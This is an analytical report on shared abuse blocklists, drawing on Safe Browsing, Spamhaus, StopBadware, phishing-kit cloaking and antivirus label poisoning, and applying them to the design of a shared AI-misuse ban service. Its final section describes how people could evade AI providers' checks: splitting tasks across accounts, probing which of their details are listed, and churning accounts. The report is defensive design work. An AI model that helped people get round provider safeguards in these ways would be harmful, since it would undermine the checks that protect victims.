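Members would also have to convert identifiers to the same standard form before hashing them, as browsers do with web addresses. The British number 020 7946 0018 is the same as +44 20 7946 0018, but the two versions have unrelated hashes. Some email services ignore dots in an address or let users add a tag after a plus sign, so one mailbox can have many addresses.

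### Comparing two private lists

Two providers could also compare their lists directly, using private set intersection. This lets them find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose provider A has a list of one million banned phone numbers, and provider B wants to know whether any of its 100 million customers are on it. Each chooses a secret power:

1. B converts its customers' numbers as before, raises each result to its secret power b, and sends them to A.
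2. A raises them to its own secret power a and returns them in the same order. It also sends B its list of banned numbers, each raised to a.
3. B raises A's list to b. Every value from either provider now carries both powers, and two values are equal only if they came from the same phone number.

B learns which of its customers A has banned, and A learns only how many customers B checked. If each value took 32 bytes, B would send 3.2 gigabytes and receive about the same amount. If a processor core could handle 10,000 values a second, each provider's share of the work would take one core about three hours. This is practical for an occasional comparison, but six providers checking one another's lists would need 30 separate runs. A shared list with a secret key would be simpler for daily use.

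Private set intersection would be well suited to measuring how much the providers' lists overlap. Some versions reveal only the number of matches, so two providers could find out whether sharing was worthwhile before either learned whom the other had banned.

The method does not check whether the entries are genuine. A could add a politician's number to its list of banned users, and B would then wrongly treat the politician as a suspect. B could enter the numbers of people who are not its customers to find out whether A had banned them. The providers would therefore need outside audits of what they entered, or a way to prove that each entry came from a real account.

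### Matching prompts that people have reworded

None of these methods will match a prompt after somebody changes a word. Converting the text to lowercase and removing extra spaces before hashing would catch only trivial changes. To catch rewording, a provider can use a model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings have embeddings close together, so the provider counts two prompts as a match if the distance between their embeddings is below a chosen limit.

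A looser limit catches more rewording but also more innocent people. A scammer may ask a model to write a text message about an unpaid parcel fee, but so may a real delivery company or someone preparing a fraud-awareness class. False matches also increase as the list grows. Suppose a list has 1,000 harmful prompts, and an innocent prompt has a one in a million chance of matching each of them. A provider that checked ten million innocent prompts a day would get about 10,000 false matches. If it also caught 100 real scam prompts, its precision would be about 1%.

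Similarity matching is also harder to do privately because it needs hashes that preserve how close two inputs are, which ordinary hashes hide. Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, attacked FLoC, a Google proposal that used similarity-preserving hashes to group people for advertising. They reconstructed at least 10% of the browsing history of 30% of users from the hashes alone. Cryptographers are working on safer methods, including the private, similarity-based blocklist in *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026).

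Sharing the text of prompts with the names removed would be risky too. EU law requires Google to share anonymised search data, and *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) criticises the European Commission's plan for relying on questionable assumptions instead of formal guarantees. Google has about 90% of the European search market, so an attacker looking for a particular person can be almost certain that the data includes them. The largest AI providers' records would create a similar problem.

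AI providers can check their users' prompts without sending them anywhere. A browser has to check a page with Google because the latest list is on Google's servers, but an AI provider already has its users' conversations. The service could send each member a set of harmful prompts, and the member could search for similar ones on its own systems. Before sharing a scammer's prompt, an analyst could remove a victim's name and other private details, and a similarity search would still find close variants.

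## Acting on a match and correcting mistakes

If an AI provider bans a customer who matches an entry on a shared list, it stops the misuse if the match is right but shuts out an innocent person if it is wrong. Milder responses do less harm to an innocent customer but give a real misuser more time.

| Response | What the provider does | What it costs an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Log the match | Records it and takes no other action | Almost nothing, unless the record counts against them later |
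| Extra review | Has an analyst look at the account | A stranger reads their private conversations |
| Warning or check | Tells the customer about the concern or asks for proof of identity | Worry, delay and handing over more personal data |
| Reduced access | Limits the number of requests or turns off riskier functions | Slower work, or work they cannot finish |
| Temporary suspension | Closes the account for hours or days | Missed deadlines, or a broken product if their business runs on the model |
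| Ban | Closes the account and tries to stop the person from opening another | Loss of the service and perhaps of stored work |

How a provider acts on a match should depend on the signal. A provider might only log a match on an IP address, but suspend an account whose phone number appears in a recent report that an outside reviewer has confirmed.

The customer also needs to know when a provider has acted against them. When Google finds harmful content on a page, it may add the page to the Safe Browsing list or label it in search results, but Google says it may also "hide search results silently". A website owner who does not know that their page has been hidden cannot object. An AI provider would create the same problem if it quietly gave a suspected customer worse answers.

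### Google's rules for showing a warning

Google says that developers who use its list in their own products may warn about a page only if the page's address matches a full hash on the list and Google's answer has not expired. This prevents warnings based on an accidental prefix match, or on an old copy of the list that still includes a site Google has cleared.

The warning must not present the danger as certain, so developers have to use words such as "suspected", "possible" or "may be". They must also link to a page that explains the threat, and may credit Google only for warnings that come from Google's data. They have to tell users that the service will flag some safe sites and miss some dangerous ones. The version 4 rules require developers to show this notice before a user turns the protection on. In the newer rules, Google asks for it only in the product's documentation, which far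 fewer people will read.

AI providers could adopt most of these rules. A provider could act only on a complete and current match, and tell the customer that another company has reported a concern without calling the customer a criminal. However, careful wording protects people less when the provider has already acted, because a banned customer can't click past the ban as people usually can with a browser warning.

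### The day Google flagged the whole web

On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google's search engine put the warning "This site may harm your computer" beside almost every result. People who clicked on a result got a warning page instead of the site. This happened because someone updating Google's list of harmful sites had entered "/" as an address, which matched every page on the web.

Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, said that engineers on call found the problem and restored the previous file, according to *Human Error Caused Google Glitch* (Eddy, 2009). She said the errors began between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time and ended between 7:10 and 7:25, so any one user saw them for about 40 minutes. *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (Gaither, 2009) reports that Google apologised to users and to the owners of mislabelled sites, and promised "more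 robust file checks".

Google had sent the update out in stages, but the stages took only 13 minutes, and the first users did not get the old file back until half an hour after that. Staged updates limit the damage from a bad file only if someone can spot the problem before the last stage. Google could also have tested the new file against a few well-known harmless sites, much as mail servers test a DNSBL with an address that it must never list. An AI service could do the same with test accounts, and hold back any update that matched far more customers than usual.

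Google also listed too much, on a smaller scale, in March 2013, when it found malware on subdomains at many hosting companies but flagged the companies' whole domains. Google said that it was hard to tell which domains each company maintained, and that it fixed the error within a day. Broad entries make a list shorter, but one bad page can then block harmless pages on the same domain. When Google merged related phishing entries into single domains in January 2008, its phishing list shrank from 206,000 sites to 13,000.

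### Immich and the mistake that came back

Immich is an open-source photo storage program that people can run on their own servers. In October 2025, browsers began showing a full-page danger warning on every site under the project's domain, immich.cloud. Rasmussen (2025) gives the team's account in *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*. Google's notice listed only "preview" sites, which are temporary copies of the program that developers use to test changes, but the warning also covered the team's internal tools.

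The team could ask for a review only through Google's Search Console, a service for website owners that requires a Google account. Google warned there that asking for a review without fixing the problem would lead to longer review times. Immich had nothing to fix, so the team explained that the pages were its own and did not impersonate anyone. Google cleared the domain a day or two later.

When the developers created another preview site, Google flagged the domain again. They suspected that Google was finding the new addresses on GitHub, where they publish their code, and mistaking the pages for imitations of Immich. They decided to move the previews to a separate domain, and It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* later reported that the team had to stop using its .cloud addresses.

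Google had corrected the entry but not its cause, and the innocent party ended up changing its behaviour to suit the classifier. An AI provider could make the same mistake with a security teacher whose lessons always look like malware development. When a reviewer clears someone, the service should therefore record the evidence and the explanation, so that the same kind of activity does not trigger another suspension.

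### People who share or inherit a bad address

An accurate blocklist can still lead a recipient to block the wrong person, because internet providers often put several customers behind one IP address or reassign an address to a different customer the next day. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues looked for shared and reassigned addresses on 151 public blocklists in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020).

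The researchers found shared addresses by contacting users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent and checking whether several answered from the same address at once. They found addresses that were reassigned daily by using the records of small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home. Over 83 days in 2019 and 2020, the blocklists contained 2.2 million addresses. At least 29,700 of them were shared, and 22,700 were in ranges where addresses were reassigned daily. About 60% of the lists contained a shared address, and 53% contained an address from one of those ranges.

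Up to 78 people were using the same listed address, and addresses stayed listed for up to 44 days. But the researchers detected only two users behind 68.5% of the shared addresses, and reassigned addresses stayed listed for three days on average. Even three days is too long if an address has a new user every day. The user counts are minimums because the method missed everyone who did not use BitTorrent, and some listings may have lasted longer than 44 days because that was the length of the longer observation period.

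Some addresses have far more users than this. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) examined traffic at a large company that delivers web content. The study identified heavily shared addresses by their traffic patterns, because one household's traffic is erratic, while the combined traffic of a crowd rises and falls smoothly each day. In tests, groups of about 75 subscribers consistently passed the threshold for heavy sharing. Heavily shared addresses made up fewer than 2% of active addresses in the older IPv4 system but carried over 40% of its traffic, and that share was growing.

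Websites already treat people behind shared IP addresses more harshly. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, examined addresses that internet providers share among many customers. Cloudflare's clients limited traffic from these addresses three times as often as traffic from others, even though bots made an average of 7% of the requests from shared addresses, compared with 13.1% from the rest. Large-scale sharing is especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, partly because North American and European organisations received most of the addresses decades ago. An AI service that relied heavily on IP addresses would therefore make more of its mistakes against people in poorer countries.

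Ramanathan and colleagues also surveyed 65 network operators, and 59% said they used blocklists to block traffic directly. The researchers recommended direct blocking during a flood of traffic meant to knock a site offline, even though it would block some innocent users. For spam they preferred greylisting, in which a mail server temporarily refuses a message and accepts it if the sender tries again. This stops the many spam programs that, unlike ordinary mail servers, don't retry. AI providers could respond to a weak match with a short delay or an extra check that a genuine customer can easily pass.

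### Getting off the list

Google notifies a website's owner through Search Console each time it lists the site, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The owner repairs the site and asks for a review. When Google (2007) introduced these reviews for malware, it said it would remove the warning within 24 hours if the site was clean.

Many site owners never ask to be removed from the list, so rechecking it automatically has made a large difference. In February 2008 Google began automatically rescanning compromised sites, and the median time they spent on the list fell from 90 days to between 15 and 20. That May it began rescanning its malware list and found that 115,000 of more than 225,000 sites, about half, were no longer unsafe. AI providers cannot rescan a person, so expiry dates matter more for them.

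Owners also need to know what is wrong. In November 2009 Google began describing the specific infection it had found, and it credits this with starting to reverse a rise in the number of cleaned sites that were infected again. Spamhaus acknowledges that the reason for a listing is "not always immediately clear", and it has added a troubleshooting step to its lookup page for addresses on its Combined Spam Sources list.

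Spamhaus's critics say that explanations are still hard to get. *Judge, Jury, and Wannabe Executioner*, an article on LowEndBox, a website about cheap hosting, describes a dispute between Spamhaus and the hosting company Mynymbox. According to the article, Spamhaus refused to delist ordinary domains because they were in a "bad neighbourhood", and usually closed the ticket when Mynymbox questioned this. Mynymbox said it had long ago removed the phishing domains that seemed to be the cause. The article presents only the hosting companies' side, and Spamhaus may have had good reasons, since hosts that promise their customers privacy also attract criminals.

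The dispute shows a weakness in the arrangement, because Spamhaus was judging a complaint about its own decision. Other list-keepers have charged for removal, and some listed companies have gone to court. A cheaper alternative is to have someone other than the list-keeper review the listing.

### StopBadware, an outside reviewer

StopBadware, which began in 2006 as a project at Harvard University's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, offered free reviews to website owners who appealed a malware listing. Owners could search its database to see whether Google or another data provider had listed their site. StopBadware also worked with Google on the criteria for listing a site, and ran a forum where volunteers helped owners find the malware on their sites.

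People often thought, wrongly, that StopBadware supplied Google's list. Google itself said so in its first statement about the 2009 error, then corrected this after the project's manager objected. An outside reviewer for AI misuse would probably face the same confusion and might be blamed for bans it had no part in.

The project also let the public see how it handled appeals. Leahy's *Announcing Review Request History* describes a page for each reported site that showed when the owner appealed, the appeal's current status and StopBadware's replies. The owner's messages appeared only if the owner agreed. An AI service could not publish individual cases so openly, because disclosing an appeal would reveal that someone had been accused. It could still publish how many appeals it received, how long they took and how many succeeded.

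StopBadware also sent hosting companies lists of infected pages on their networks. In *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) studied 28,548 addresses sent to 41 companies between 2010 and 2015. The reports helped get those pages cleaned up, but the researchers found no evidence that the companies became better overall at dealing with later infections.

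In 2010 StopBadware left Harvard and became an independent non-profit, with initial funding from Google, PayPal and Mozilla, according to Dark Reading's *StopBadware Spins Off From Harvard's Berkman Center For Internet & Society* (2010). In 2015 it became a university project again, at the University of Tulsa under Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore, who had earlier studied phishing take-downs. In 2016 it was still reviewing sites on three malware lists. The non-profit closed in 2020, and its website stopped working about a year later.

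StopBadware's history of itself lists these changes of status but not the reasons for them. Two likely causes are that Google's free reviews and automatic rescans had made an outside reviewer less necessary, and that the project depended on voluntary support. AI providers could avoid the second problem by requiring outside review in the service's membership terms, so that it would continue even if a company lost interest.

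### How many flagged accounts would be innocent?

The base rate matters as much for accounts as for web pages. In an example with assumed figures, an AI provider has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to serious misusers. Its detection system catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users.

An independent reviewer then examines every flag and confirms 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones.

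| | Serious misusers | Innocent people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the system | 900 | about 10,000 | about 8% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 810 | about 100 | about 89% |

Without the review, eleven of every twelve flagged people would be innocent. The review spares about 9,900 innocent people but lets 90 more misusers go. If each case took half an hour, the 10,900 reviews would take 5,450 hours, about a year's work for three analysts, which a company with 100 million accounts could afford.

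The benefit depends on how carefully the reviewer works. A reviewer who trusted the system and confirmed half of the wrong flags would leave 5,000 innocent people on the list, and precision would be 14%. Precision also depends heavily on the true number of misusers. If there were 10,000 of them, it would be 47% before any review.

If other providers copy the first flags without reviewing them, they shut out the same 10,000 innocent people. If a second provider reviews the 910 confirmed cases just as carefully, and independently of the first review, 729 misusers and about one innocent person remain flagged. Real reviews will be less independent than that, but even a partly independent check is much better than copying.

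### What is different about an AI ban

A person can use the same AI model to write letters, translate documents, study and program, so a ban takes away all of these uses at once. At present, if one provider bans someone by mistake, that person can go to another. A shared list could remove that option, and a company that keeps a second provider as a backup might lose both on the same day.

People who test AI systems are especially likely to suffer from this. A safety researcher may spend the day trying to get models to give dangerous answers, and a security tester may ask for working attack code to try on a client's network with the client's permission. Both may hold accounts with several providers to compare models, and could lose every account.

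Providers could keep a register of known researchers and send any match involving one of them to a specialist. Providers should still review registered researchers, because criminals would otherwise apply for registration or steal a researcher's account. Registration also cannot be the only way to show good faith, since students and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them. A researcher who has publicly criticised a provider has another reason to want someone outside the company to decide the case.

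The hardest problem for appeals is secret evidence. Google can show a website's owner which pages it considers harmful, but if an AI provider tells a scammer exactly which requests led to the match, the scammer learns what to avoid next time. Yet an honest customer who is told only that they broke the rules cannot explain that the messages were for a fraud-awareness class, or that somebody had stolen their password.

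A provider could tell the customer the type of misuse, the approximate dates and whether another company's report contributed to the decision. It would withhold the detection method and any details about victims. An outside reviewer could see everything, ask the customer questions and give a verdict. This process is much fairer than sending a form letter, though less fair than showing the customer all the evidence.

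OpenAI and Anthropic let banned users appeal to the company. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they ban people by mistake. Complaints on social media are a poor guide, because a scammer may also claim to be innocent and the provider cannot publish the conversations to show otherwise. The number of successful appeals gives only a minimum, because many wrongly banned people will open another account or give up instead of appealing. A provider could get a better estimate by having someone re-examine a random sample of its bans, including those nobody appealed.

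A shared service would also need a rule for who handles appeals. Customers should be able to appeal to the provider that closed their account, since they may never have dealt with the company that reported them. The provider would pass the appeal to the reporting company, which would have a few days to defend or withdraw its report. If the company did not answer, the other members would stop acting on the report.

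After a successful appeal, the service would have to tell every member that had received the report. Safe Browsing can correct a mistake by changing a site's status, because the browser checks again on a later visit. An AI provider's ban stays in place until someone lifts it, so each member would need to record which decisions it based on each report. The service should also count how many of each member's reports it withdraws. In September 2012 Google temporarily stopped using an outside phishing feed because it contained too many false positives, and an AI service could likewise suspend a careless member's reports.

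### When to act before anyone has checked

The argument for automatic action is that some harm happens too quickly for human review. Google has found that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes. During one week in June 2013, 28.6 million Safe Browsing users received malware warnings after a campaign infected more than 7,500 sites, and Google employees could not have approved each warning. Similarly, if an AI provider finds a customer using its model to break into hospital computers, the damage may already be permanent by the time an analyst reviews the case the next morning.

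The reply is that urgency does not make the flags more accurate. Automatic action does more good than harm only if

harm prevented per misuser stopped > cost per innocent person × (false flags ÷ true flags)

In the example above, there are about 11 false flags for every true one, so acting on the flags does more good than harm only if stopping a misuser prevents more than 11 times the harm that the same action does to an innocent customer. An hour's suspension would easily meet that condition for a serious attack, but a permanent ban from several providers might not.

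The most serious kinds of misuse are probably also the rarest, which makes the ratio of false flags to true cases worse. If only ten of the 100 million customers were trying to build a biological weapon, the same system would catch nine of them and flag about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 for each true case. Preventing a mass killing would justify even that many false flags, but only if the suspension prevented it. Suspension would do little to stop someone who could get the same help from a model on their own computer.

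This favours short automatic holds over automatic bans. A provider could stop the suspicious activity, move the case to the front of the review queue and restore access after 24 hours unless a reviewer had confirmed the flag. If the 10,900 flags in the example were spread evenly over a year, about 30 would arrive each day, which a small team could review in time. The innocent customers would lose at most 10,000 days of access in total. If the provider banned them instead and each took a month to win an appeal, they would lose about 300,000 days.

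A faulty update like Google's could still produce millions of flags at once, far more than the reviewers could keep up with. The provider could guard against this by pausing automatic holds when the number of flags suddenly jumped, but attackers who learned about this safeguard could flood the service with false reports to trigger a pause, then begin their attack while it lasted.

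## Protecting the service from evasion, false reports and attack

Phishers, spammers and others who lose out when a service lists them have fought back in three ways. Evasion means changing their behaviour so that the service does not detect or list a harmful item. Poisoning means sending the service false reports so that it lists harmless items or clears harmful ones. Some have also tried to force the operator to close, usually by flooding its servers with traffic.

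### Phishing sites that hide from scanners

A service that checks a web page has to open it, and the page's owner can choose what each visitor sees. Many phishing sites use cloaking, which means showing an error message or a harmless page to any visitor that appears to be a security company's scanner rather than a possible victim. Phishers also send out different links that redirect to the same phishing page, so blocking one link leaves the others working.

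These methods take little skill, because criminals can get ready-made phishing kits that include them. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found 600 kits that blocked visitors from particular IP addresses, 439 that examined the visitor's browser, and 284 that had no evasion. Many kits contained nearly identical evasion code. Most of them also blocked the addresses of several research institutions that scan the web, so once one kit maker identified a scanner, others could hide from it too.

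Researchers can measure how well evasion works by planting harmless imitations of phishing sites, reporting them and timing the response. For *PhishFarm* (2019), Oest, Safaei and colleagues planted 2,380 sites that imitated PayPal, with its permission, and reported them in batches to ten anti-phishing organisations. According to slides from a talk at SecWeb, a web security workshop, browsers blocked 49.4% of the sites without cloaking, after an average of 126 minutes, but only 23.0% of the cloaked sites, after an average of 238 minutes. Blocking also failed in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox.

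The PhishFarm figures make the blocklists look slower than they were, because each batch of sites was reported to only one organisation, and some list-keepers may not have heard about a site for hours. In a larger test, described in *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) reported most of their sites to Google and several other organisations at once. They planted 2,862 sites in six rounds between May and December 2019 and checked each one at least every ten minutes for a week. The table gives the share of pages Google listed at any time during that week.

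| Type of page | Listed on desktop | Typical time to listing | Listed in mobile Chrome and Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 92.9% | 57 minutes | 57.8% |
| Visible only on mobile devices | 100% | 55 minutes | 0% |
| Cloaked and reached through a shortened link | 86.1% | 2 hours 58 minutes | 25.9% |
| Visible only after the visitor interacted with the page | 0% | – | 0% |

Microsoft's SmartScreen listed 93.2% of the pages that used no evasion but took almost three times as long as Google. It also caught 42.6% of one batch of the interactive pages, but only because it mistook some scrambled code on them for malware. Both companies missed nearly all the other interactive pages because their scanners did not behave enough like people. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that an extra delay of two hours can lead to up to 20% more victims.

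The first row of the table would be 99.6% without the September round, when Google listed only 64.8% of even the simplest pages. The researchers traced much of the drop to PayPal, whose system had stopped visiting most of the pages people reported to it. PayPal fixed the problem after the researchers pointed it out. The fault at this one contributor had probably reduced Google's coverage by about a third, although Google was also receiving the reports directly.

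### Was the mobile gap fixed?

A service can detect a threat and still fail to protect the people exposed to it, as happened with the mobile-only phishing pages. Google listed all of them on desktop computers, where the phishing content never appeared, but none in mobile Chrome or Safari, where victims would have seen it. Mobile Firefox did much better because it used the full desktop list.

Browser makers had fixed the complete failure that PhishFarm found, but the second study showed that a large gap remained. In mobile Chrome and Safari, coverage of pages without evasion ranged from 100% in May to 13% in November. Google acknowledged the gap and said it was working on it. Opera added new data sources and found that this also removed the differences between its desktop and mobile warnings.

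In December 2019 Chrome introduced real-time checks for users who opted in, including on phones. These may have narrowed the gap, but they came too late for Oest and colleagues to test. In *PhishFarm Block List Latency Monitoring*, the Anti-Phishing Working Group has since proposed a permanent monitoring programme based on the same method. A new round of planted sites would be the best way to find out whether phones now get the same protection as desktops.

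### Sending evidence and finding whole campaigns

Cloaking works partly because the scanner cannot see what the person reporting the page saw. Google's Suspicious Site Reporter, a Chrome extension, lets people send a screenshot, the page's code and the chain of links that led to it. In the PhishTime study, Google listed 90.7% of cloaked pages reported this way, compared with 20.4% of similar pages reported by address alone. Pages reported with evidence typically took about ten hours to be listed, compared with 38 minutes for those reported by address alone, but after five hours an equal share of both had been listed. The researchers ran this comparison only once and with one type of cloaking.

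Reports also help with real phishing sites. *PhishLang* reported evasive sites that the blocklists had missed. Google's detection of one type then rose from 35% to 73%, and SmartScreen's detection of another rose from 18% to 86%. The reports may not account for all of the increase, because the lists might have found some of these sites later without help.

A different approach is to look for what a campaign's sites have in common. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and writes rules for finding the rest of the campaign. The system found 77,391 addresses missing from the researchers' original data, or about 750 per campaign. Of these, 80.5% were later flagged by at least one of 90 security scanners.

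The study treats the other 19.5% mainly as phishing sites that were still evading the scanners, but some may have been harmless. The researchers found no false positives among top-ranking websites, but that check could not detect a small shop's site wrongly identified as phishing. A rule that covers hundreds of sites needs more careful checking than a single entry, because a mistake in the rule can put hundreds of harmless sites on the list.

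### Antivirus companies that copied one another

False reports can do more damage when the companies that receive them copy one another. The security company Kaspersky deliberately created some false labels and showed the antivirus industry how far a single one could spread. PhishTank was also vulnerable to false reports, since members could build a good voting record with little effort and then misuse it.

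In Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, Kaspersky describes how a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to label it as malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal, where security companies could see each other's verdicts. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then created 20 harmless files, falsely labelled ten of them as malicious and uploaded all 20. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies had flagged the ten files. Kaspersky presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010.

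"Up to 14" is the highest count, so fewer than 14 companies may have copied some of the labels. *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), on the WeLiveSecurity blog of Kaspersky's rival ESET, noted that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky also accepted that some scanners might have flagged a file because their own rules were too aggressive. But the pattern still showed that some companies were adopting labels without checking the files.

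Kaspersky mainly blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers often used hundreds of thousands of files, could check only some by hand, and classified the rest partly by how many scanners flagged them. A company that correctly cleared a harmless file could therefore lose marks for "missing" it. AI providers could face the same pressure if journalists or regulators judged them by how many of their competitors' reports they acted on.

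KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported a similar experiment by Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company. Dr.Web sent testing laboratories two slightly modified files and told them that both were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files anyway, and a week later about half of all the products did. Boris Sharov, Dr.Web's chief executive, said a company that analysed every file itself would "never be fooled like this".

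Some readers of the article thought this was unrealistic. One pointed out that more than 100,000 new malware samples appeared every day, so companies had to divide the work. Another argued that in a true collaboration, companies would not all repeat the same analysis. These are good reasons for companies to trust each other's analysis, but each still needs to know whether the others did any. If 14 companies have flagged a file and 13 of them copied the first, only one has analysed it.

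### The sabotage allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious allegation. Two anonymous former employees said Kaspersky had tricked rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said its staff altered copies of important files to make them look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals would flag the originals too. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he believed were copying its work.

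Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim itself. It said an unknown party had tricked it in November 2012 into flagging files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming service Steam. Sharov also doubted the allegation and questioned its timing, because relations between Russia and the United States were worsening.

The evidence that somebody carried out such attacks is much stronger than the evidence that Kaspersky did. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer software on customers' computers. Dennis Batchelder, who ran the company's antimalware research, took about six hours to work out that the software had been quarantined because it closely resembled an altered copy that Microsoft had already classified as malicious. His team later found thousands of files altered in this way. AVG received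 waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, and Avast found doctored network drivers. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers.

Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit. He said the whole industry was vulnerable because "our systems were based on trust", and he wanted to fix that first. Companies became less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and spent more on catching false positives. AVG said the bad samples stopped after it added special filters and improved its detection. By 2015 security executives thought the problem had become much smaller, so better checking seems to have helped even though nobody had proved who was responsible.

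### False complaints against Tor

In October 2024 someone made computers in the Tor network look like attackers without breaking into any of them. Tor hides people's locations by passing their traffic through relays, which are computers that volunteers run. Internet traffic carries its sender's address, but the sender can falsify it. The attacker sent connection attempts to many networks and gave the relays' addresses as the source.

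Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) says the attacker aimed at decoy machines and at networks that send complaints about such attempts, sometimes automatically. The complaints went to the relays' hosting companies, including OVH and Hetzner, and some of these companies threatened to suspend the operators. In the Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network*, gus (2024) wrote that the attacker seemed to want the relays' addresses on blocklists.

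Volunteers and the security company GreyNoise helped trace the traffic, and its source was shut down on 7 November, 18 days after the complaints began. A few relays had temporarily gone offline, but Tor's users noticed nothing. However, the operators each had to defend themselves, and some still had blocked or suspended accounts after the attack ended.

Many of the complaints came from a single security company. Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator, wrote that the company did not filter out forged addresses and that it cited VirusTotal results as evidence that an address was infected. Those results would be weak confirmation if other companies had reported the address because of the same forged traffic. The company later acknowledged the need for a quick way to identify forged addresses, according to a message on Tor's mailing list.

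False complaints also make people less likely to read genuine ones. In reply to Bourdon, Corallo (2024) told other network operators that large hosting companies received too many worthless complaints to investigate them. He had started discarding all complaints from networks that never answered his questions. Confirming who sent a report would not have prevented the Tor attack, because the complaining company used its own name and may have believed its reports.

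### Attacks on list-keepers

Other attackers have tried to take list operators offline with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers send a server more traffic than it can handle. Two of the three best-known operators attacked this way have since closed.

| Target | Year | What the attackers disrupted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirusoft | 2003 | The list and the means of appealing | Closed, after listing every address |
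| Blue Security | 2006 | The service, its website and thousands of other sites | Closed |
| Spamhaus | 2013 | The website, email and some supporting networks | Survived, with its list still available |

Joe Jared started Osirusoft in 2001 as a DNSBL that combined several other lists, according to *Status of relays.osirusoft.com* (2025). It was widely used when attacks on it began in August 2003. In *Osirusoft Blacklists The World*, NSXDavid wrote that his site was listed and that he could not appeal because the service was under attack. He phoned Jared, who said he was closing the service and would list the whole internet to make people stop using it, which Jared apparently did later that day.

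A page on OsiruSoft's website, still online in 2008, says the list had contained no valid data since 26 August 2003. Jared explained there that mail servers were still sending him a huge number of lookups and that administrators would ignore the problem if he did not answer, so he answered that every address was on the list. His attempt to get rid of the traffic made other people's mail bounce. He also mentions that a company had sued him, so he was under pressure from more than the attacks.

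Blue Security also relied on reports pooled from many people, though it was not a blocklist. Its customers reported spam through a program called Blue Frog, and the company pressed the spammers and the businesses they advertised to remove those customers from their mailing lists. In 2006 a spammer known as PharmaMaster sent the customers more spam and threatened to continue unless they left the service, according to TechSpot's *Blue Security stops anti-spam operations*.

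According to a report on the Information Security News mailing list, PharmaMaster also attacked the company's servers at five hosting sites with up to two gigabytes of traffic a second. When Blue Security redirected visitors from its website to its blog on a shared hosting service, the attackers targeted the blog, and thousands of other blogs went down. *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down* (Krebs, 2006) reports that hours after the company announced in May that it was giving up, another attack took its farewell message offline. By then the company had hired a specialist in defending websites, and the attack also hit thousands of other sites.

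Spamhaus survived a much larger attack in March 2013. Prince (2013) reports in *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet* that the traffic against its website grew from 10 gigabits a second to 120. Prince's company, Cloudflare, absorbed this by spreading it across data centres around the world. The attackers then turned to the networks that connected Cloudflare to the internet, and the operator of one large network reported more than 300 gigabits a second. They also attacked internet exchanges in London, Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Hong Kong.

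The list stayed up during the 2013 DDoS attack because Spamhaus distributed it separately from its website. Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus under major dDOS* (2013) reported that the website and main mail server were down, while the servers and mirrors that supplied the list were still working. Spamhaus (2013) said the flow of data to 1.7 billion mailboxes "was never interrupted". But most people on the list could not get a listing reviewed until the website and email returned. Attackers then hit the Composite Blocking List, a related service, which left no public way to get off that list either.

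The list could be available and still give wrong answers. Cisco's *Chronology of a DDoS* (2013) says the attackers appeared to have hijacked at least one of Spamhaus' IP addresses and set up a server there that answered "listed" to every query. Mail servers that relied on those answers rejected legitimate mail. The standard DNSBL test with 127.0.0.1 would have detected both this problem and Osirusoft's final answers.

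The courts did little to deter attacks. A Dutch court sentenced Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who was linked to a hosting company on Spamhaus' list, to 240 days in jail but suspended all except the 55 he had already served, according to Security Affairs. KrebsOnSecurity (2014) reported that a London teenager had pleaded guilty over the attack.

### How people might attack an AI service

An AI provider has one advantage over a web scanner. Its own computers process every request, so users cannot cloak what they type. They can still disguise a request's purpose or divide a task among several accounts or providers.

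Attackers could also test which of their details were on the shared list. Suppose a scammer's phone number is on it, but their email address and payment card are not. If providers refuse a match immediately, the scammer can try to open accounts, changing one detail each time, and learn in a few minutes that they need to replace only the phone number.

A network that keeps opening accounts can survive even if providers eventually find every one. If it opens 100 accounts a day and each lasts five days, it will have about 500 working accounts at any time. Finding them twice as fast would reduce that to about 250. Recognising the network's pattern when it opens an account could reduce the number much further, but a mistaken pattern would also shut out more innocent customers.

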